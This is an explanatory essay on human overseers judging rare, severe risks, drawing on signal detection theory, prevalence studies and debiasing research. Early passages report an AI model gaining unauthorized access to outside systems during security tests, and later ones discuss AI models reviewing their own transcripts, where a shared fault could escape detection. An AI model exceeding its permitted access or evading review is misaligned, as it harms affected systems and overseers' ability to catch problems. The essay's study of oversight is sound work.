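# Can AI tools lastingly improve how human overseers judge rare, severe risks?

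## The overseer's task and what lasting improvement means

A human overseer of a dangerous process reviews cases or assesses a system, and can stop it, flag a problem or escalate to someone with more authority. Examples include radiologists who read mammograms, security officers who watch baggage scanners and staff who review what AI systems did during testing. Almost everything they look at is harmless. Their job is to identify the few cases, or the one unlikely outcome, that would do severe harm. People make systematic errors about such rare risks. For instance, they miss a larger share of the bad cases when those cases become scarce.

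Psychologists use the term "debiasing" for any intervention that aims to reduce a systematic error of judgment. AI systems can now deliver such interventions by advising on a case, discussing it or supplying practice. But even a good AI system may not improve an overseer's judgment, and any improvement may not last three months.

### Detection and estimation

Overseers do two different jobs, and an intervention that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

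In detection, the overseer decides whether the case at hand is one of the rare bad ones. Mammography and baggage screening are the classic examples. A newer one is reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of how rare the bad cases can be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was looking for occasions when Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same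 four incidents and nothing else as severe. Counting one transcript per incident, that is about one bad case in 120 million.

In estimation, the overseer states how likely a severe outcome is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting on aims their developers did not intend). They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

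Nobody can mark an overseer's risk estimate right or wrong the way they can mark a mammogram reading. If an overseer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and none happens, that barely helps show whether the true chance was 1% or 0.01%, because a year without a catastrophe is very likely either way.

Vague wording makes the difficulty worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims in words: severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80% would put the chance of unmitigated misalignment at 0.2%, while one who takes them to mean 10% and 55% would put it at 4.5%, more than twenty times as high. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, complained at a conference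 panel that experts' hedges such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but without numbers an outsider cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

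Overseers must also decide whether a risk warrants an alarm, and two parties who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

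### Counting errors in 10,000 cases

The basic terms are easiest to see in numbers. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 cases, of which 10 are truly bad, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Safe cases | 500 false alarms | 9,490 correct rejections | 9,990 |
| Total | 507 | 9,493 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that are truly bad, here 0.1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that it is well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Laboratory experiments seldom use a prevalence that low. For their meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues counted anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence, since the usual laboratory baseline is 50%. Applying results from such experiments to one bad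 transcript in many millions requires a large extrapolation.

A miss is a bad case that the overseer passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that the overseer flags as bad. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often either happens. The overseer in the table is right about 95% of the time, while someone who passed every case without looking would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every bad case.

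Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such decisions, splits performance into two parts. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, describes the theory's simplest form, in which every case yields some amount of evidence on a single scale. Bad cases tend to yield more evidence than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer picks a point on the scale and flags every case above it.

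Sensitivity, written d', is how far apart the two ranges lie, and so how well the person can tell bad cases from safe ones whatever their readiness to flag. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different quantity.) The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person demands before flagging. If both ranges are bell curves of equal width, the two follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

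d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The hit rate of 70% becomes 0.52 and the false-alarm rate of 5% becomes −1.64, so d' is about 2.17 and c is about 0.56. A criterion c of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the overseer is reluctant to flag.

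Suppose an intervention raises the hits from 7 to 9. If false alarms stay at 500, d' rises to about 2.9, and the overseer has become better at telling the cases apart. If false alarms climb to about 1,870, d' is unchanged, and the overseer has only become readier to flag. That may still be worth the extra false alarms, since in the research that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, the shift with prevalence was mainly in the criterion, not in d'.

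Calibration, the most important measure for estimation, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the 507 flagged cases, 7 (1.4%) were bad. An overseer who gave each flagged case a probability of 1.4% and each passed case 0.03% would be perfectly calibrated. One who gave every flagged case 50% would have the same hits and false alarms but would greatly overstate the danger. Calibration is not enough by itself, because an overseer who gave all 10,000 cases 0.1% would also be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell the bad cases from the rest. Tetlock therefore pairs calibration with resolution, the degree to which a person's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not.

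In real work, most of this table is unknown. Somebody usually follows up the flagged cases, but the 3 misses go unnoticed among 9,493 passes. Measuring an overseer's d' or criterion therefore requires cases with known answers. One way to do this is to seed such cases among the real ones.

### Where to set the threshold

How much evidence an overseer should demand depends on the costs of false alarms and misses as well as on prevalence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates this with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to drive or cycle to work. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, cycling into the rain is a miss, and the two errors can have different costs.

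The best threshold comes from weighing those costs by their probabilities. Call the prevalence p. Before the overseer looks at a case, the odds that it is bad are p/(1 − p). The likelihood ratio of the evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence would be in a bad case than in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio give the odds after looking. Flagging is the cheaper choice, on average, when those odds multiplied by the cost of a miss exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule. Flag when

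likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

"Cost" means the difference between the wrong action and the right one, so it includes any benefit that the error throws away.

If p = 0.001 and a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the first term is 999, the second is 1/10,000, and the threshold is about 0.1. The overseer should therefore flag a case unless the evidence is at least ten times as typical of a safe case as of a bad one. This means flagging any case with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad.

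Most people would find a threshold of 0.1 surprisingly low, and the overseer in the table uses a much higher one. Under the bell-curve assumption, the likelihood ratio at which a person starts to flag is e raised to the power d' × c, or about 3.4 for this overseer. Moving to 0.1 with no gain in d' would cut misses from 3 in every 10,000 cases to about one in every 60,000, while false alarms would rise from 500 to about 4,900 per 10,000 cases. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, total harm would fall from 30,500 to about 6,500, but the overseer would have to flag about half of all cases. A higher d' would ease that burden. At d' = 3, the best threshold produces about 2,300 false alarms and slightly fewer misses.

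The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and each of them is open to dispute. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 10,000 times, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 10, and the same overseer is flagging too readily. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag sets off. It matters little if the flag sends a transcript to a second automated scan, like the 9.2 million in Anthropic's search, but much more if it halts a production line or sends a healthy woman for a biopsy. The burden per flag also rises steeply once there are more flags than people can check. Prevalence is an estimate too, which connects the two jobs. An overseer who believes that one case in 10,000 is bad, when the truth is one in 1,000, will set the threshold near 1 instead of 0.1 and pass cases that deserved a flag.

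### Aids and training

An AI-delivered intervention can take several forms:

- Advice. The AI system gives a score, a warning or a recommendation on the case in front of the overseer.
- Dialogue. The overseer talks through a case or an estimate with a chatbot, which can produce counterarguments or point to evidence the overseer passed over.
- Feedback. After each decision, or after a batch of them, the overseer learns which ones were right.
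- Practice cases. The system selects or generates cases with known answers, often with many more bad ones than real work contains.
- Recalibration. A statistical correction adjusts the overseer's probabilities after the overseer has stated them. If the events that someone puts at 5% have in the past happened 1% of the time, the system records 1%.

The most important distinction in judging AI tools is between aids, which help while they are in use, and training, which should keep helping afterward. Advice is an aid. Recalibration is the purest form of aid, because it improves the recorded number without changing the person. Practice cases and feedback are usually training. Dialogue is an aid when it addresses today's case, and training when it teaches a habit of checking the base rate first.

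Scores collected while the aid is running measure the person and the tool together. Concluding from them that the person's judgment has improved is a common mistake. The person may have learned something from seeing thousands of good recommendations, learned nothing, or stopped looking closely, and the combined score cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that it is strange to put so much effort into human probability judgment when AI may soon match or surpass the best human forecasters. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, answered that she wants predictive tools to take her up to the point of decision, with a human responsible for what happens next. Her position leaves open how good that human's unaided judgment must be, but it does mean that someone must be able to tell when to overrule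 the prediction.

### Four tests of a lasting gain

Training that claims to improve an overseer should pass four tests.

1. Unassisted. The gain shows up when the tool is off.
2. On new cases. The gain shows up on cases the overseer has not seen before. Fresh cases of a familiar kind are the minimum. Transfer in the stronger sense means a gain on kinds of cases, or on tasks, that the training did not cover.
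3. After a delay. Retention is the part of the gain that remains after weeks or months. If hits rise by 20 percentage points on the day of training and stand 8 points above the old level three months later, retention is 40%.
4. With misses and false alarms both counted. Fewer misses alone prove little, since anyone can reach zero by flagging everything.

Interpreting the fourth test requires the threshold rule. Consider again the overseer who moves from 7 hits and 500 false alarms to 9 hits and about 1,870 false alarms. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm, counted in false alarms, falls from 30,500 to about 11,900. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, the total rises from 800 to about 1,970. Because the same change in behavior can be a success in one workplace and a failure in another, whoever runs the test has to decide how much worse a miss is than a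 false alarm before seeing the results. For estimates, the equivalent is to check whether people still understate the large risks and whether they have begun to overstate the small ones.

An aid that is always on may not need to pass the first test. If a hospital always reads mammograms with the software, what matters to patients is how well the radiologist and software perform together, so it is not a failure if the radiologist would do no better alone. The other tests still apply to the pair, which has to do well on new cases, keep doing well as months pass and cases change, and avoid overwhelming staff with false alarms.

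The exemption does not apply in three situations. First, tools go down, and if the work continues during an outage, the overseer has to rely on unaided skill. Second, tools make errors while running normally, and an overseer can catch a wrong recommendation only by judging the case independently of the tool. Third, someone has to check the tool itself, before it goes into service and at intervals afterwards, and a person who can judge cases only with its help cannot do that. This third situation is close to routine in AI oversight. Claude carried out the second stage of Anthropic's search through Claude's own transcripts, and Anthropic's risk report included a section containing Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A fault that the reviewing model shares with the models under review could go unnoticed at both steps, unless a person reading the same records unaided could spot it.

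## Which way people err about rare outcomes

People can flag too few cases or too many, depending largely on what they know about how rare the bad cases are and whether anyone corrects their mistakes. They can also overestimate or underestimate small probabilities. Training that makes overseers more willing to flag helps those who flag too few cases but harms those who already flag too many, so anyone who wants to correct these errors has to measure them first.

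### More misses when bad cases are scarce

The best-known error is the low-prevalence effect, the rise in misses when bad cases become rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found it in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

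The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that no patient depended on the laboratory session. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, though people may also look harder when they know they are being tested. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Calculated from these rates, the criterion was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. Their d' was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so they may also have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic.

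Most laboratory results are closer to a pure change of criterion. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. False alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. By the same formulas, d' hardly changed (2.3 to 2.4), while the criterion rose from about 0.9 to 1.5.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 such comparisons from their 29 publications. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, a difference expressed in standard deviations, and subtracted the value at low prevalence from the value at roughly 50%. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), so people demanded far more evidence when targets were rare. For d', g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is indistinguishable from zero. They expect the criterion effect in a new study to fall between −3.50 and −0.10,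 so that study should also find that people demand more evidence for rare targets, but how much more is hard to predict. The same range for d' is −0.66 to 0.92, so sensitivity could still fall in some tasks. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

There are signs of publication bias. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts (p = 0.013 on the standard test), as one would expect if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. If they are wrong, the true average is smaller than 1.80 but unlikely to be zero. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for their analysis. There are also exceptions. For example, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because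 the task was easy.

Extrapolating to very rare events is harder. In the meta-analysis, the criterion effect grew by about 0.05 for every percentage point of difference between the two prevalences being compared, and most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. If that linear trend continued, a fall in prevalence from 1% to one in a million would add almost nothing to the effect, because it is less than one percentage point. But the same fall would raise the odds against a bad case about ten-thousandfold, and a person who responded to the odds would become much more reluctant to flag.

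People sometimes miss rare targets even when they look straight at them. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, tracked the eyes of 16 people who searched for a letter T among L shapes. Displays alternated between a kind that contained a T 95% of the time and a kind that contained one 5% of the time. People looked at the rare targets as quickly as the common ones, but were less likely to report a rare target after looking straight at it. This effect was about twice as large when the rare target also had its own color, so that people seldom saw that particular target. Low expectation of a target and lack of practice with it both seem to contribute. People also give up sooner when targets are rare, which psychologists explain with a separate threshold for quitting the search.

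Oddly, telling people after every case whether they were right makes the reluctance worse. The criterion effect was nearly one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave this feedback than in experiments without feedback (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). Summaries after a block of cases made no reliable difference, but all six results for such summaries come from one publication.

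### Flagging more as bad cases disappear

Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues use "prevalence-induced concept change" to mean that people widen a category as its instances become rare.

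The effect still appeared when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. It appeared with both sudden and gradual declines, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. In another experiment, students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening.

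In the last experiment, the one closest to oversight, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A board like this could conclude that researchers were behaving as badly as before even though they had improved.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that feedback can determine which of the two errors people make. They repeated the dot task online with 60 people and analyzed the results of 51. Each person did the task once with feedback after every dot and once without, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their d', a measure of how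 well they could tell the colors apart, stayed about the same.

Their explanation is that people adjust to what they can observe about their own judgments. Suppose someone misjudges 10% of bad cases and 10% of safe ones. If 50 of 100 cases are bad, they make 5 misses and 5 false alarms. If only 10 are bad, they make 1 miss and 9 false alarms. Someone who hears about each mistake will think they flag too readily and will cut back. Someone who gets no feedback notices only that they now answer "no" most of the time. They may suspect they have become too reluctant to flag, and start flagging borderline cases to compensate.

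Judging each case against other recent ones may have the same effect. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a theory in which a borderline case looks more extreme once the extreme ones are gone. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on a category that became rare. It erred in the opposite direction, finding only 61% of the rare items on an imbalanced test, because a system trained to minimize errors makes fewer of them by favoring the common answer. A detection tool trained only for overall accuracy could therefore have its own version of the low-prevalence effect.

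Widening is weaker and less consistent with realistic materials. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells while prevalence fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found greater reluctance with feedback. Without feedback, it found only a slight shift in the opposite direction, which could be chance.

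Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, compared how medical staff judged X-rays when 80% showed a fracture and when 20% did, with no feedback during the task. When fractures were rare, doctors who regularly see hip fractures leaned toward "no fracture", while others, including dentists, pediatricians and students, leaned toward "fracture". The evidence is weak because the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04) and neither group's own shift was significant.

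Knowledge of the base rate could explain why professionals become reluctant to flag abnormalities even without feedback. The radiologists in the hospital study received no feedback on the cases they passed, but they knew that cancer is rare in screening. In the blood-cell study, professionals who started without feedback were already reluctant to flag cells when half of them were abnormal, perhaps because of habits formed at work.

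This makes it hard to predict how someone who reviews the records of AI systems will err. Like the ethics proposals, the records are text, the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is often blurred, and the reviewer may seldom learn which verdicts were wrong. These conditions favor a widening definition of unacceptable conduct. But a reviewer who knows that serious incidents are extremely rare has the same reason as a radiologist to doubt each suspicion. The same person could make both errors, flagging trivial oddities and explaining away the one real incident.

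### When reluctance to flag is rational

Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most natural circumstances. A person who seems to see a flying saucer should doubt it, because flying saucers are so improbable. The threshold rule agrees: the rarer the bad cases, the stronger the evidence a flag requires. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study with monkeys, includes the formula that turns the rule's threshold into the best criterion:

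best c = ln(threshold) / d'

Consider an overseer with a d' of 2 who reviews 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. The best criterion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Misses among 100 bad cases | False alarms among 9,900 safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 56 | 160 |
| 100 | about 0 | 16 | 1,580 |
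| 1,000 | −1.16 | 2 | 5,570 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the best possible overseer misses 90 of the 100 bad cases and raises 5 false alarms. That makes 95 errors, slightly fewer than the 100 made by someone who never flags anything. But if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the same behavior does more than ten times as much harm as the best criterion would. The argument that reluctance is rational therefore applies to flying saucers but not to disasters, unless false alarms are also very harmful.

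By the same arithmetic, the clinical criterion used by the hospital's radiologists was the best choice at a prevalence of 1% if missing a cancer is about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and at the usual 0.3% if it is about 270 times as bad. They flagged too few women if a missed cancer is worse than that and too many if it is less bad, even though they missed 30% of the cancers. These are rough figures from pooled results on selected cases, but they show why a rise in misses does not by itself prove that a threshold is wrong.

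People can take rewards and penalties into account when judging rare outcomes. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both how often a target appeared and what people earned or lost for detecting or missing it. Detection fell as targets became rarer, but people still maximized their expected reward, once the analysis accounted for rewards not feeling proportional to their size. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often. An overseer who hears complaints about every false alarm and nothing about misses may be responding sensibly to the incentives, in which case the incentives need correcting.

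Still, some of this reluctance is hard to justify, however one weighs misses against false alarms. A sensible threshold leaves doubtful cases unflagged, but in the dot experiment people with feedback also failed to flag some of the bluest dots once blue was rare. People also don't always readjust when prevalence changes. In the blood-cell study, some people worked with feedback until the share of abnormal cells had fallen to 20%, and then without feedback at 50%. The novices in this group kept their strict criterion for calling a cell abnormal throughout the 120 cells at the higher prevalence (0.83 in the first 60, 0.91 in the last 60), and the professionals did not readjust either. An overseer trained when incidents are rare could make the same mistake when they become more common.

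### Risks people read about and risks they experience

People can also overestimate or underestimate how likely a rare outcome is. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterward. Their doctor, who knows the same figure, may have vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to ask whether a rare event affects people differently when they know about it from experience.

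In one experiment, 100 students made a series of choices between two options. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds. The other half had to learn them by clicking two buttons that produced sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before choosing. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled gave them too little.

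These weights are inferred from people's choices, not from the odds they state. Someone may correctly say that a loss has a 10% chance and still choose as if the chance were 20%. Most of the older evidence that people give rare events too much weight also comes from described risks. Elke Weber, who co-wrote the study, had worked with other colleagues to review experiments on choices between a gamble and a sure thing, and all 226 choices they found came with a description of the odds.

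Small samples explain much of the underweighting. The students typically stopped after about 15 clicks per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This is partly due to chance. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source with a 10% event, about 392 will see it once or never, although the average is two. The effect is stronger for rarer events. An overseer who has handled 500 cases, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, has about a 61% chance of never having seen one. Hertwig and colleagues also considered whether people give too much weight to their latest experiences.

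The experiment used students, tiny stakes and probabilities no lower than 2.5%, so its conditions were quite different from those of a catastrophic risk. But it suggests why staff who have watched thousands of harmless runs may be unworried by a risk that alarms a director who has only read about it. It also suggests that a written warning and a set of practice cases could shift the same overseer's judgment in different directions.

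### Too close to the middle, or too far from it

When people state small probabilities as numbers, they often state them too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews evidence that people avoid the ends of the scale, which makes rare events look likelier than they are and near-certain ones less certain. One cause is that the scale stops at zero. If the true chance is 0.1%, an estimate can be far too high but at most 0.1 percentage points too low. If one person estimates 0.01% and another 1%, each is off by a factor of ten, but their average is about 0.5%, five times the true chance. Another cause is that people move their estimates toward 50% when they feel they lack some of the facts.

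This does not justify making every forecast more extreme. Han and Budescu also analyzed about 10,000 forecasts each of inflation, growth and unemployment from a European Central Bank survey, in which experts spread probabilities over a range of outcomes. They calculated afterward which adjustment would have brought each forecast closest to the actual result. More than half of the inflation and unemployment forecasts would have been more accurate if the experts had been less confident. These results show that even experienced forecasters can err in either direction, although economic forecasts are not estimates of rare disasters.

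The scale used in a question also affects people's answers. In the three experiments of *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), the choice of scale, such as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", strongly affected how large people's estimates of unlikely hazards were. Showing people the likelihoods of other risks for comparison reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but it did not reduce the effect of the scale. An AI tool that supplies such comparisons could therefore lower estimates without making them consistent across scales. If a team changes its question format between two assessments, an apparent change in risk may come entirely from the new format.

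A person's stated probability and behavior can err in opposite directions. An overseer may put a one-in-10,000 risk at 1% on a form but work as if it were impossible because they have never seen it happen. Lowering their estimate to the correct figure would not make them more careful.

### Telling the errors apart

The detection checks below rely on seeding cases among the real ones.

| Symptom | Likely error | Measurement that tells them apart |
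|---|---|---|
| Many misses, few false alarms | Criterion too strict, or poor sensitivity | Calculate d' and c from seeded cases at realistic prevalence, and compare c with the best value for the agreed costs |
| Overseers pass obvious bad cases | Quitting too early, or not recognizing what they see | Seed clear-cut cases and record the time spent on each |
| Flags hold steady while real incidents decline | A widening category | Mix old borderline cases in with new ones, unmarked, and see whether verdicts have changed |
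| Experienced staff dismiss a risk that worries readers of the report | Too little weight on experienced risks, or too much on described ones | Compare the number of incidents staff have seen with the number expected, and both groups' choices with the agreed costs |
| Estimates for rare events cluster around a few percent | Pull toward the middle of the scale | Compare many past estimates with how often the events happened |
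| Estimates jump when the form changes | Response format | Ask the same people about the same risk in both formats |

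## Debiasing training without AI: what lasts and what transfers

Psychologists were training people to avoid systematic errors long before AI systems could help, so an AI-delivered course has to do better than that older training, not just better than no training. The older training also costs very little per additional trainee once a game or video has been produced.

Instead of training its staff, an organization can redesign the decision, for instance by making the safe option the default. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* that training suits infrequent and uncertain decisions better, because a default works only if somebody already knows which option is best. Nobody knows in advance which response to an unfamiliar warning sign is best. Their argument still needs testing, since none of the 100 experiments they reviewed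 compared the two approaches directly. Of the 32 that tested training, warnings or feedback alone, only 5 took place in the field.

### One hour with a game

The best-known results come from *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015). A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the work and chose six biases that it considered harmful to intelligence analysis. Volunteers in Pittsburgh, most with some college education, were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, acted them out and suggested remedies. The game put players in situations that provoke the same biases. After each level, it showed players how biased their decisions had been, then gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

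Everyone took a test before training, another right after it, and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The table gives the improvements as Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations (not the d' of signal detection).

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, at follow-up | Video, at once | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot: thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
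| Confirmation bias: seeking and reading evidence so that it supports one's hypothesis | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Attribution error: explaining conduct by character and neglecting circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring: giving too much weight to the first figure one meets | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection: assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
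| Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance to a typical case | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects for an hour's work. In the two experiments the games cut overall bias scores by 46% and 32% at once, and by 35% and 24% at follow-up, so about three quarters of the gain remained after two or three months. (About a fifth of the players did not return for the last test.)

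Right after training, people who had watched the video were better at naming the biases and telling them apart than people who had played the game. Yet in the first experiment, the players were clearly less biased. Morewedge and colleagues suspect that the game's personal feedback and practice made the difference, though the game was also longer and more engaging.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the experiments had no untrained group. Each effect compares people with their own earlier scores, and people can improve on a test just by taking it again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to biases. They too were less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played debiasing games. Some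 of the gain in the table therefore probably comes from practice at the test. The evidence on anchoring is weaker still, because answers to the questions meant to measure it were not very consistent with one another.

### Tests that resemble the lessons

The follow-up test was another version of the questionnaire that people had already taken twice, and the researchers who had trained them sent them the link. Anyone who remembered the game would have known what sort of mistake to look for, a hint that overseers don't get at work.

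Morewedge and colleagues tested whether people had learned more than the game's specific puzzles. Their confirmation bias test contained six kinds of problem, and the game taught three of them. Right after training, players improved about equally on the taught kinds (d = 0.78) and the untaught kinds (0.79). Eight weeks later, the gain was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the untaught ones. The players had evidently learned something general, but the test used questionnaire items, and the players knew the study was about bias.

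Few studies have tested whether debiasing training lasts or transfers. Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for such studies and screened 52 papers after removing duplicates. Of these, 29 were off topic or were not experiments. Among the remaining 23, 12 had measured bias at least 14 days after the training, and only one had measured transfer. This is a thin record, and 11 of the 12 tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases. None followed people for more than 12 weeks.

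Korteling and colleagues counted training as transferring only if people behaved differently in a realistic situation unlike the training, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. Six papers did not meet this standard because their tests used only similar items or questions about what a person would do. The strict standard suits overseers, because their training is meant to change what they do on an ordinary working day. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say that debiasing training substantially improves real decisions.

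The games also look less impressive beside the average result for teaching about biases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials that could be pooled, the average improvement over control groups was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of design flaws, and there were some signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

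A pooled average cannot show how long the improvement lasts, and Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether it carries over outside the classroom. They do report that representativeness seemed hard to overcome. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the project, two of the reviewers add that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge", but overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Games did better than lectures. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, likewise said in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what a bias is.

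This conflicts with the Pittsburgh results, where representativeness showed the largest gain and confirmation bias also fell. Differences in method could explain much of the conflict. Morewedge and colleagues compared people's scores before and after training, on a test written to match the course, while the pooled trials compared trained students with controls on many different tests. The game may also be better than most teaching. Either way, before expecting effects of 1.0 from a new course, with or without AI, it is worth checking what the control group did.

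### A Challenger launch in disguise

The one test of transfer that met Korteling and colleagues' standard concerns a severe risk. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered the detective game to students in three graduate programs at HEC Paris, a business school. Players learn to look for evidence that would prove a hunch wrong. For example, if a cake made with honey turns out well, a baker can test whether the honey mattered by leaving it out and keeping everything else the same.

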